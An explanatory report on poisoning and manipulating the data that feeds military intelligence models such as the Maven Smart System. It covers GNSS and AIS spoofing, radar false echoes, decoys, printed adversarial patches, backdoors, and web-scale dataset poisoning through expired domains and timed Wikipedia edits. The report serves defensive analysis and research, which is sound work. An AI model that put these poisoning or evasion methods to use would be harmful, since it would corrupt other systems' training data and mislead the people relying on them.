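# Data poisoning and manipulation of intelligence and sensor pipelines, and zero-trust data architectures as a defence

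## How sensor and source data reach an analytical model

Armed forces and intelligence services collect far more drone video, satellite pictures, radar returns, intercepted messages, captured papers, news articles and social media posts than their staff can look at. They now pass much of this material to machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by people. One model may find vehicles in a picture, while another summarises a thousand documents or ranks targets for an officer to consider. Each model's output depends on the data it receives, so an adversary who cannot break into the model can still try to change that data.

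The pipeline is the chain from sensor or source, through storage, labelling and training, to a model's output and the report that people write from it. Data poisoning, strictly, means deliberately corrupting the data a model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves, though many writers use the term more loosely for almost any bad input. One defence applies zero trust, the network security principle of trusting no user, device or network location by default and checking every request. How much this helps depends on who can write to the data at each stage.

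### What goes into the Maven Smart System

One real pipeline is the Maven Smart System, the US military's flagship software platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, and its main contractor is the data-integration company Palantir. The project's first product was a modest object-recognition algorithm for video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that, a week into combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy.

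The Maven Smart System now combines drone video, ground radar, signals intelligence, documents and synthetic aperture radar (which can image the ground through cloud) on a single map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. Officials say the system takes in about 6 million pages of text a day, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. In September 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, named logistics, force readiness and budget data among the newer uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

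The number of people who can enter data into Maven has grown along with its feeds. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS extrapolated from that figure to roughly 80,000 about a year later. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened accounts to all its commands, including reserves, and Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* reports that the Marine Corps describes the platform as government-owned and contractor-operated, so the people who can enter data also include contractor staff.

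Much about the system's internal workings remains unpublished. Outsiders know about them from demonstrations, procurement records, a book by the reporter Katrina Manson and Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed. To trace a single item, they have to piece its route together from these sources and from how such systems generally work.

### One frame of drone video

When a drone's camera captures a frame of a road, electronics turn the light on its sensor into an array of numbers. Other instruments add the time, the aircraft's position and the camera's direction. These additions matter as much as the picture because they let an analyst place a truck at a particular crossroads at 14:05. An adversary can manipulate this data without a password by parking a dummy truck on the road, throwing a net over a real one, or transmitting a false navigation signal so that the aircraft records the wrong position.

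The frame then travels by radio, often through a relay, to a ground station and into storage. Relay operators, network administrators and any intruder who gains control of their machines can alter it on the way. Arif (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial AI*, lists communication links and the points of storage and labelling as targets alongside the sensors. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* judges people more vulnerable than the data, the algorithms or the computing power. Many sensors came with their own data formats, as CSIS noted, and somebody has to convert these before the data can appear on a shared map. Conversion also alters the frame, and software that rounds a coordinate or drops a time zone changes the record without any intruder being involved.

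From the store, the frame can go two ways. In live use, a previously trained detector draws a yellow box around the truck, and a person confirms or rejects the label. The same person can then compare the available aircraft and order a strike in the same interface.

Sensor data also reaches a model through training, which starts with labelling, where someone marks an object in an image, such as a truck, and names it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took on the geospatial side of Maven in January 2023. According to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency wants to turn its analysts' structured observations into labels, send more of their feedback to the models and explore synthetic labelling. NGA reports millions of labels so far and has planned to buy more than $700 million worth of labelling from industry. Hired annotators, analysts and label-generating software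 can therefore all write to the training set. A false label doesn't change the image, so someone has to compare the two to catch it.

During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Engineers control this step, along with whoever supplied the starting model, if there was one. In Project Maven's early years, labelling, model-building and user feedback ran in parallel, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and NGA's plans for analyst feedback suggest a similar arrangement. The pipeline is therefore partly a loop, and an analyst who wrongly confirms a yellow box may be supplying a training example for the next detector.

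The finished report is the stage furthest removed from the original imagery. NGA feeds Maven's detections into several other platforms, and Palantir has shown detections from an outside AI system entering Maven, where a language model could query and analyse them. A commander who reads that three launchers moved north overnight may therefore be reading one model's summary of another model's detections. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, pointed out that this is why poisoning influences people passively. People have to see propaganda for it to work, but the user of a poisoned system may never see the planted material, only its effects.

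### One public post

Anyone with a social network account can add data at the point of collection, for example by posting a photograph and a line about military lorries in a town. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, outline a system that combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and nearby civilians' posts about unusual movements to produce a ranked list of targets. The posts are by far the easiest of these inputs to fake.

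Militaries could in principle rely only on their own sensors, signals intelligence and human sources, which remain under their exclusive control, as Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* explains. But decision-support systems generally work better with more data, so their owners have reason to add commercial and open sources. A US force nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after one such mixed system misled analysts about its cargo. Poulson's *Budgets Confirm Tech Inquiry's Reporting on Scope of Project Maven* describes subcontracting records from 2021 or earlier in which the firm Clarifai received more than $25 million for work that included a content filter for captured enemy material and publicly available information. The records show that public material had a route into Maven, but give little indication of how much public text Maven takes in now.

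A photograph posted on a social network often passes through a company that gathers and resells posts before it reaches an analyst. The network may compress the photograph and strip out its time and location. Both the network and the reseller can change the record. The post can then go to several destinations.

An analyst may cite a post from an anonymous account in a report, which then enters the store as an official document that names the account only in a footnote or not at all. A user may also upload the post itself. Maven Threads, one of Maven's language tools, analyses documents that users upload, so a user acting in good faith can introduce a planted file.

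The longest route bypasses military collection. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* points out that companies train commercial language models partly on public web text, and that the Pentagon offers such models to its staff through a portal called GenAI.mil. Maven's language tools have also run on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude, which the government ordered out of Pentagon work in 2026 after a contract dispute. A post that a company's web crawler picked up could therefore influence what an officer reads years later, though it is unclear whether a single post would have any measurable influence.

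### Four kinds of interference and one innocent look-alike

INSS counts tampering with training sets, pre-trained models and upstream knowledge stores as data poisoning. This category is too broad for defenders, because each kind of tampering does damage in a different place and needs a different repair.

Data poisoning proper changes the training examples or their labels. Retrieval poisoning plants false documents in a store from which a model retrieves information to answer queries, without changing the model itself. Spoofing sends a sensor or receiver a false signal that it processes as real. Evasion alters an object or input so that a trained model produces the wrong output, such as when a pattern painted on a vehicle causes a detector to classify it as scrub. Drift involves no attacker. A detector becomes less accurate because conditions change, for example when snow falls, a technician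 fits a new camera or the enemy buys a different lorry.

| | What changes | What remains once the cause stops | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training examples or labels | A faulty model | Find the bad data and retrain, or replace the model |
| Retrieval poisoning | Documents in the store | The false documents | Delete them, and correct reports that relied on them |
| Spoofing | The signal at the sensor | False readings in the archive | Mark the readings as suspect, and compare other sensors |
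| Evasion | The object or input | A weakness the model already had | Harden the model, or look with another kind of sensor |
| Drift | The world, or the equipment | A model that no longer fits | Retrain on recent data |

These can overlap. If a spoofed reading goes into the archive and an engineer later trains a model on the archive, the spoofing has become poisoning, possibly without the adversary having planned it. Retraining on recent data is the right response to drift, but it does harm if an adversary has been filling that data with falsehoods. Drift and tampering are hard to tell apart. The Atlantic Council's researchers warn that complex AI-enabled systems will have accidents, which makes foreign interference difficult to distinguish from ordinary failure.

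### What the attacker wants, can reach and knows

Attackers who poison data can have different goals. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* distinguishes non-targeted attacks, which reduce a model's overall performance, from targeted ones, which produce an output the attacker has chosen. Non-targeted attacks are easier to notice because accuracy falls on ordinary tests. A targeted attack might make a detector classify one type of missile boat as a fishing vessel without affecting its other results, so average accuracy would barely change. An attacker may also want a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a chosen pattern is present. A tester who does not know the pattern will probably miss it.

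People's access to the data pipeline ranges from almost none to almost complete. A person with the least access controls only a stretch of road or a social media account. People with a user account, annotators and data suppliers have progressively more, and the engineers who train the model have the most. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, concludes that a compromised engineer would give an attacker the best chance of success, but would also be the most difficult and riskiest option.

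For some attacks, the main obstacle is learning which model the target uses, what its engineers trained it on and what happens to its outputs. RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from US military AI and found many of them infeasible in practice, because they required too much knowledge and an impractical form of access. This is a useful corrective to the academic literature, which suggests that most such systems are in constant peril. But the study concerns objects that escape detection, and it predates the arrival of language models in Maven. Someone who plants a false article needs to know very little about the model that will later process it, because the article only has to look worth collecting.

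### Why states take an interest

Conti's larger argument is that the United States should poison other countries' systems. He would do this in peacetime, while the adversary is still training its models, as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. He reasons that poisoning data takes far fewer resources than detecting it. Corrupted data may make a misidentification statistically more likely, he says, but cannot guarantee one. Much of the benefit would come from doubt, since officers who distrust their targeting software hesitate or go back to slower methods. He concedes that the adversary might keep using the damaged system anyway, and might blame Washington when it killed civilians. He also thinks the United States is particularly exposed to poisoning because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets.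 The article cites no case of a state having done this successfully, so it is better evidence of interest in poisoning than of the capability to do it.

Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict does not bind such an operation in peacetime and recommends following its principles as a matter of policy. Samuel White, of the National University of Singapore, finds this gap troubling. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), he argues that the law works fairly well once fighting has begun. A poisoning operation that its planners could reasonably expect to cause injury may count as an attack, however delayed the effect. But states will mostly poison data before a war, and harm that appears later does not bring the earlier act under the law of armed conflict. Human rights law fills only part of the gap. White would look to the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision for cases that the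 written rules do not cover, though he admits that the orthodox view limits it to armed conflict and that it would not provide clear rules.

Conti and White disagree about a fact that underlies the legal question. Conti supposes that planners can confine the effects of poisoned data to a military model by using triggers that work only in defined military situations. White thinks the effects seldom stay contained, because civilian and military users share and reuse datasets. Who is right probably depends on how the poisoned data enters. An insider who alters a weapons laboratory's private training set might well contain the effect, while someone who poisons a public image collection can't control who downloads it.

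The British Foreign Office funded RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (September 2026), which examines how attacks on military AI may affect credibility, escalation, trust and attribution between rival powers. According to the report, earlier work mostly considered AI systems that function and paid little attention to what happens when someone disrupts them. Attribution looks especially difficult because drift can also make a model fail. A government whose warning model fails during a crisis has to decide whether a rival attacked the model or whether it was out of date.

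### Authentic is not the same as true

Authentication proves which device or person produced a record and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not prove that the record is accurate.

Suppose the drone's camera attaches a cryptographic signature to every frame. The signature is a short code that only that camera could have computed, and it no longer matches if anyone changes a single pixel. It therefore exposes tampering by anyone who handles the frame afterwards, including a relay operator, a storage administrator or an intruder. It offers no protection against deception or error before signing. If the truck on the road was a plywood decoy, the frame still gets a valid signature, and the detector may still put a yellow box around the decoy. A spoofed position or an observer's honest mistake also gets a valid signature.

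Data can be wrong without an adversary's involvement. On 28 February 2026 a US cruise missile struck a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports Central Command's preliminary assessment that US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school. It is unclear whether AI contributed; officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely explanation. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes such gaps as a general problem in targeting, because targeting workflows depend on incomplete, outdated or badly maintained data. As far as anyone has reported, the maps were genuine and nobody had tampered with them, so checking a digital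 signature would not have revealed the error.

Accurate data can also fail authentication. A resident's photograph of a real missile launcher may reach an analyst after three reposts, with no time, place or name attached, and fail every test of authenticity. A service that discards whatever it cannot authenticate will lose this photograph.

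## False signals and decoys at the point of collection

An adversary can deceive a correctly working sensor by manipulating what it measures, such as a radio signal, a laser echo or a parked aircraft. The best-documented examples involve satellite navigation, because interference with it affects thousands of civilian ships and flights.

### Why a receiver accepts a counterfeit signal

A receiver for GPS, or for any other global navigation satellite system (GNSS), works out its position from the time that radio signals take to arrive. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when it sent the signal. The receiver multiplies the delay by the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond, to get a distance. Its own clock is slightly wrong, so the distance it measures to satellite *i* is

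ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the error of the receiver's clock. Position has three coordinates, which makes four unknowns with the clock error, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

A spoofer transmits imitation satellite signals whose delays all fit one false position, so the receiver computes a consistent but wrong location. The codes of ordinary civilian GPS signals are public, so an imitation can match them exactly. A simple receiver tends to follow the strongest copy of each code, and the genuine copy is very weak. The satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, according to ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*. Jacobs, in *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*, compares their signal to the power of a 20-watt light bulb spread across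 the whole Earth. A modest transmitter nearby can easily overpower it. Some newer signals carry proof of their origin, but an adversary may still be able to replay genuine ones, and the added delay shifts the computed position.

Jamming is cruder than spoofing, and Ivo Müürsepp of Tallinn University of Technology described it to ERR News as "shouting over the real signal". A jammed receiver usually loses its position, which leaves a gap in the data, while a spoofed receiver keeps supplying positions that look normal. One interference source can have both effects. ERR's *GPS-i häireid on tulnud aina juurde, kuid lennuohutus siiani ei kannata* reports that an aircraft's receiver may lose the signal or its display may show a false location when someone interferes with it.

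### Ships and aircraft that broadcast the wrong place

Large ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and rate of turn through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) so that other ships can avoid them. Aircraft have an equivalent called ADS-B. Analysts collect both because they are a cheap way to follow traffic around the world live. The position normally comes from the vehicle's own satellite receiver, so if someone spoofs the receiver, a working transmitter broadcasts the false position to everyone in range.

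Standard messages in both systems also lack proof of who sent them, so a person with a suitable transmitter can broadcast under another ship's identity or invent a ship. Crews enter some fields by hand. Pole Star Global's *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield* describes crews near the strait who replaced their ship's destination with "China Owner and All Crew", apparently hoping to avoid being shot at.

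After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, ships in the region appeared to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land, as Hunt reported in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (2026). Hundreds bunched into near-perfect circles on live maps. AIS data showed one tanker travelling at an impossible 102 knots. A model or an analyst could catch errors like these with simple checks, such as comparing speeds with a limit or positions with a coastline.

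Other false tracks are more believable. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 10 March, ships off Ras Al Khaimah in the United Arab Emirates appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. The tracking platform MarineTraffic concluded that the movements were false because they did not match the ships' reported headings or the movements of other vessels at the time. A simple count of ships approaching the strait would have included them. Some tankers also stopped transmitting, or their signals no longer reached anyone, so real ships were missing from the tracking data too.

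### How many ships and flights

Several commercial tracking firms and the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which issues security advisories to merchant shipping, published counts for the Gulf. Starboard Maritime Intelligence gave its figure to The Insider, the Russian investigative outlet that published *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*.

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | Result | Source |
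|---|---|---|---|
| Windward | 28 February | More than 1,100 ships with disrupted navigation | Hunt |
| Lloyd's List Intelligence | 28 February to 3 March | 1,735 events on 655 vessels | Hunt |
| Starboard | From 28 February | At least 1,000 ships | The Insider |
| Pole Star Global | From 5 March | 231 of 3,396 vessels with suspicious positions | Pole Star Global |
| JMIC | 24 hours to 10 March | More than 600 disruption events | Schuler |

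Windward found more affected ships in one day than Lloyd's List Intelligence found in about four, so the firms probably use different criteria for counting a ship as affected. Pole Star looked for impossible jumps and for ships that vanished and reappeared, which would miss a ship that the interference displaced only slightly. All these firms sell maritime data, so they have the means to measure the problem but also a reason to publicise it. Their figures support an estimate of hundreds of ships, probably more than a thousand, but not a much more exact one. The interference was continuing in November 2026, when *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) put it at up to 1,000 ships a day near the strait, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

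The largest count for the Baltic comes from governments, which told the International Civil Aviation Organization that Russian jamming had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025, or about 1,000 a day, according to TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*. In April, jamming affected an average of 27.4 percent of flights in the region. "Affected" is a broad term here, since most of these aircraft carried on using other navigation equipment.

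Public interference maps use reports from aircraft, and colour an area red when more than 10 percent of the aircraft that crossed it within a day reported a loss of accuracy. The maps probably undercount successful spoofing, because a receiver that has fully accepted a false signal may not detect any loss of accuracy.

Fixed receivers avoid part of this problem. Rzeczpospolita's *Królewiec zgłusza sygnał GPS na wschodnim Bałtyku. Konsekwencje dla żeglugi* reports that researchers at Gdynia Maritime University and the company GPSPatron recorded repeated jamming in the Gulf of Gdańsk from the direction of Kaliningrad, sometimes for up to 20 hours. Parsonson's *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country's North Coast* (2026) reported in late August that Poland's Institute of Telecoms had recorded major disruption along the northern coast on 63 percent of days that month.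 But a fixed receiver detects interference only in its own surroundings. Radio waves travel in roughly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth shields low-flying aircraft near Tallinn while those higher up lose their signal. One sensor over a city can therefore detect interference while another at a different altitude detects none.

### Deception, or a shield around a refinery

Most of these ships and aircraft were probably not the intended targets. Müürsepp says that the Russian systems are mainly meant to protect strategic sites from drones, and that Russia has allegedly put many small jammers on mobile phone towers, each covering a radius of about 25 km. ERR News' *Flight safety in Estonia not compromised by Russian GPS disruptions* reports that disruption in the Baltic rose again after Ukrainian drones repeatedly struck ports such as Ust-Luga. In the Gulf, Starboard's analysts suspect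 that coastal states in general, possibly including the Emirates and Qatar, are responsible for interference, and Western analysts think that US forces are also using it to protect their bases. An analyst who attributed every misplaced tanker to Iran could therefore mistake other countries' air defence for Iranian interference.

Interference meant to protect a site and deliberate deception can use the same equipment and produce the same false record. They differ in what the operator wants other people to believe, which analysts have to infer from the circumstances. Protective interference tends to shift the reported positions of many unrelated receivers at once, and to rise and fall with the threat of attack. Deception more often involves one vessel, whose owner uses the false position to hide something.

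In September 2026, Windward reported a possible case of AIS deception (MarineLink, *Windward Maritime Report*, 2026). A Chinese research vessel had stayed in one spot in the Bashi Channel, inside the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, for several days while its AIS reported a position elsewhere. A faulty transmitter could explain the mismatch, but jamming would probably have shifted the reported positions of nearby ships too. Deception is more likely, and evidence that the ship had done this before would strengthen the case for it.

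It can be unclear who is responsible for interference even when the interference is obvious. Two large waves of GPS jamming hit northern Europe in November 2026, and a Finnair flight approaching Kuopio had to climb away before landing from another direction. In *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, Katola (2026) reports that a Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia for the interference over Stockholm, while an analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic with its tracker off. Both could be right, since the ship could have been working for Russia. Finding the transmitter would still not show whether its operator meant to deceive anyone.

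### False echoes in radar and lidar

Radar measures distance by timing the echo of a radio pulse. In a form of replay, an adversary's equipment can record the pulse and send it back slightly late, so that the radar displays an object farther away than the equipment itself. Each microsecond of delay adds 150 metres, because the radar assumes the pulse spent half its time travelling out and half coming back. The equipment can also shift the frequency of the returned pulse to give the false object an apparent speed. Cheaper methods need no electronics. A metal reflector with the right shape makes a small boat return the echo of a much larger one, and a cloud of metallic strips fills the display with echoes that hide what is behind the cloud.

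Lidar does the same job with laser light. An attacker can create false points in empty space with flashes of the right colour and timing, but has to aim at a small, often moving detector, which limits the range. Very dark or mirror-like surfaces can hide real objects by returning too little light.

Interference aimed at navigation can also affect radar. An EU maritime security centre warned in March that the disruption in the Gulf had affected radar systems. According to Jacobs, jammers around Iran left faint patterns in radar-satellite images, which the technologist Sean Gorman used to find interference after the closure of Iranian airspace removed the civilian aircraft that normally report it.

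### Decoys, and tyres on bombers

A decoy gives the sensor a real object to measure that is worth much less than it appears. An inflatable missile launcher has roughly the right outline from above. Its makers can add a heater to imitate an engine in infrared, and a metallic coating to return a radar echo. An aircraft painted on tarmac costs even less, but it has no height, so its shadow is wrong and a radar image shows flat ground. The realism a decoy needs therefore depends on which sensors will observe it and how closely.

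Other measures are meant to stop a real object from being recognised. In August 2023, satellite pictures showed tyres covering the wings and upper fuselage of Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels-2 air base. By October 2024, bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024). Russia also painted aircraft as a countermeasure, as Oleniak notes in *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires*.

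Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained the tyres on Russian aircraft at a CSIS event in 2024. She said that if somebody puts tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying" it from above. In *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, The War Zone took this as confirmation of its earlier theory that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare their view of the target with a stored image.

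Moore's remark is good evidence of how the US military understands the tactic, but weaker evidence that it works. According to Business Insider, she called it the "classic unclassified example" but gave no test results and named no models. When the tyres first appeared, The War Zone wrote that their effectiveness was unknown and that they might also break up the bombers' infrared signature. The tyres are cheap enough that Russia could sensibly use them even if they rarely helped.

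### Printed patterns and what happened outdoors

Researchers have tried to use calculated patterns to do deliberately what the tyres may do by accident. A program starts with random colours and adjusts them repeatedly until a chosen detector's confidence score for a vehicle falls. The researchers then print the pattern, often called an adversarial patch, and photograph it from above. Two outdoor experiments had very different results.

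In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) retrained YOLOv3, a widely available detector, on overhead pictures of cars. They put a patterned sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof, or laid three long patterned strips on the ground around the car. They filmed three cars with and without the patterns, from a tenth-floor balcony at 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector gives each possible object a score from 0 to 1, and software normally reports only objects that score above a cut-off.

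The patterns cut the average score by 25 to 80 percent in the results for individual cars, although the paper's summary gives the upper figure as 85 percent. Whether a car is still detected depends on the cut-off. A car that scored 0.9 would still appear at a cut-off of 0.5 after a 25 percent fall, but would disappear after an 80 percent fall. The score for one car in the street fell from 0.914 to 0.288. Du and colleagues plotted the detection rate across a range of cut-offs, and it differed considerably between cars, so there is no single before-and-after rate.

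The results also varied with the setting. With a pattern on its roof, a white car kept only 20 to 29 percent of its score in the street but 75 percent in the car park. Distance may explain some of this difference, but the lighting, scene and pattern also differed. The strips on the ground worked better than the roof patterns in computer tests but worse outdoors. Random colours also lowered the score in the computer tests, by 22 to 51 percent on ordinary images. The outdoor trial had no random printed pattern for comparison, so some of the measured effect may have come simply from covering part of the car.

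The attackers in this experiment had complete knowledge of the detector and designed their patterns on pictures of the same street and car park. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, RAND, 2022) describes a harder test. The researchers fixed a 4-foot-square pattern to the roof of a Jeep and put others on the ground along its route through the Mojave Desert. A drone recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet, with some climbs and descents. The researchers ran four versions of another common detector on the footage and found no frame in which the patterns worked as intended.

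The same patterns had worked when the researchers pasted them into images on a computer. Average precision falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. For the version trained on low-altitude drone pictures, the larger pattern cut it from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 0.71. Close-up phone pictures of the printed sheets also triggered false detections, so printing had not ruined the patterns.

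The printed pattern most likely failed because of its size. Some of the patterns came from satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 cm of ground, so a square pattern 160 pixels wide would measure 48 metres on each side. The printed sheet was about one-fortieth as wide. Even on the computer, shrinking a pattern to 89.5 percent of its original size cancelled its effect. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that such patterns do not seriously threaten overhead detectors, at least with the models and methods of the time. But they had not designed most of the patterns to work at different sizes, and their attempts to do so did not help.

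The two trials seem compatible. An attacker who knows the detector, the camera's usual height and where the vehicle will park can probably lower the detector's score, but will probably fail if they have to guess. Most adversaries facing a military drone have to guess. This fits the RAND finding in the previous section that such attacks often require impractical knowledge.

Later research has added more computer tests than field trials. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report that a pattern pasted onto the cars cut accuracy from 56 to 6 percent. Simulated weather alone cut it to 34 percent. Their table of outdoor results repeats Du and colleagues' figures, so it is not a second successful outdoor test.

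Evidence about angle and distance comes largely from simulation. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested a camouflaged vehicle from every side and from ground level up to 60 degrees above it. The camouflage worked better from steeper angles, because the tyres and other uncovered parts that reveal a vehicle were out of view. In the rendered scenes of *ComplicitSplat* (2025), detection worsened at all five camera heights between 12 and 30 metres, far below the usual height of a large reconnaissance drone. *VFACamou* (2026), which proposes camouflage for soldiers to wear, states that most studies neglect real conditions and that people easily notice the patterns.

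Attacks on ship detectors also work better when the attacker knows the model. In *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), patches made detectors miss 18 to 23 percent of the vessels they had previously found if the attacker knew the model, but only 5 to 8 percent if the model was unfamiliar. Each figure is based on fewer than 40 images. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points, so bad viewing conditions can help an attacker as well as hinder one.

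### How a false reading becomes a training example

An archived AIS record may contain little more than a ship's identity, a time and a position. That day's warnings, and the tracks of other ships whose reported positions jumped at the same moment, may be in another database or not be stored at all. If an engineer later trains a model of normal shipping on the archive, the false straight tracks off Ras Al Khaimah count as real voyages. The model may then predict traffic that never existed, or fail to flag a ship that really does follow such a track.

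False ship positions can also corrupt the training of image-recognition models. Engineers can label ships in satellite images cheaply by matching each image to AIS positions from the same moment. If someone has spoofed a ship's receiver, the matching software labels empty water as a ship and leaves the real ship, a few kilometres away, unlabelled, and the detector learns from both errors. Decoys can also enter the training data through analysts' feedback if an analyst confirms an inflatable launcher as genuine. No public account seems to trace a fielded military model's error to any of these routes, but each requires only ordinary reuse of data.

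Companies that depend on AIS have begun to clean the data. The energy analytics firm Kpler told customers in March that it had increased its monitoring to filter out erroneous positions, according to Schuler. Such a filter easily removes a tanker reported at 102 knots, but it may miss a ship whose reported position is off by 300 metres. Interference is heaviest around the ports, straits and air bases that military analysts most want to understand, so deleting every suspect record would leave a model with the least training data about those places.

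Keeping a false or misleading record can even be useful if it is labelled correctly. A detector trained on pictures of bombers covered with tyres learns to recognise the aircraft if the pictures are labelled as bombers, but learns to overlook them if the pictures are labelled as empty tarmac.

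## Planted material in open and commercial sources

Analysts use open and commercial sources partly because their own satellites and intercepts can't cover everywhere at all times. Open material often arrives faster than classified material, and analysts can show it to allies without exposing a secret source. But nobody controls what the open web as a whole contains. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, argues that governments, armed forces and analysts increasingly rely on data and models they do not fully control, which lets an adversary attack them through their ordinary working routines.

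### Web datasets that change after someone lists them

Many of the image datasets that developers use for training are lists of web addresses and captions. Anyone who wants the pictures downloads them from those addresses, perhaps years after the list was compiled. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the picture at an address can change in the meantime. When a domain name expires, someone else can buy it and serve different pictures from the same addresses. They called this split-view poisoning because the people who compiled the list and the people who download from it see different pictures.

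In 2023, about $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned pictures. To test whether those roughly 40,000 pictures would be enough to affect a model, Carlini and colleagues replaced pictures in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. Only 1,000 poisoned pictures made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60 percent of their attempts. They also bought some expired domains and logged the requests, which showed that people were still downloading these datasets regularly.

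Their second attack targeted Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia. The copying program processed articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a given article, mostly to within about 30 minutes. A false edit made just before then would stay in the copy even after a volunteer had removed it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues made no edits. They estimated from past records that the attack could have worked on 6.5 percent of English articles, and on a median of 8.2 percent across the other languages they examined. They expected account bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker below those figures.

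Researchers searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison the data. The only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

### What maintainers have fixed since

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If a dataset lists the hash of each original picture, a downloader can discard any picture that no longer matches. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now come with hashes, and the most popular download program has an option to check them. The 2024 re-release of another LAION dataset also lists hashes, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, although the re-release was meant to remove links to suspected child abuse images (LAION, 2024). Three large datasets released after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper had no hashes.

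The hash check discards a lot of data, which may explain why adoption is patchy. One dataset from 2018 listed 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Websites routinely resize and recompress pictures, so a strict check would have discarded 62 percent of the surviving pictures, probably almost all of them harmless.

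For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order. Volunteers took about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if the copying lasted 24 hours, an edit at a random moment would fail for roughly 90 percent of articles (1 − 2.5/24). Holding each copy for a day while trusted editors corrected it would also help. Wikimedia has since changed its copying process. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now directs users from the old copies to a new kind of export, which developers build from a separate data table, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. They dropped the mid-month copy in January 2026, according to another Wikimedia Phabricator entry. None of these pages presents the change as a defence against timed edits, so it was apparently made for other reasons. The 6.5 percent figure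 describes the old process, and the new one could be safer or less safe.

Neither defence suits Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages that many developers use to train language models. It has no trusted original to compare a page with, and no editors to correct it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a false comment planted on one of its pages would end up in a training set. They simulated the planting and posted nothing on live sites. About 3.4 percent of the pages had a comment section, 71.9 percent of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those passed the usual quality filters:

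0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

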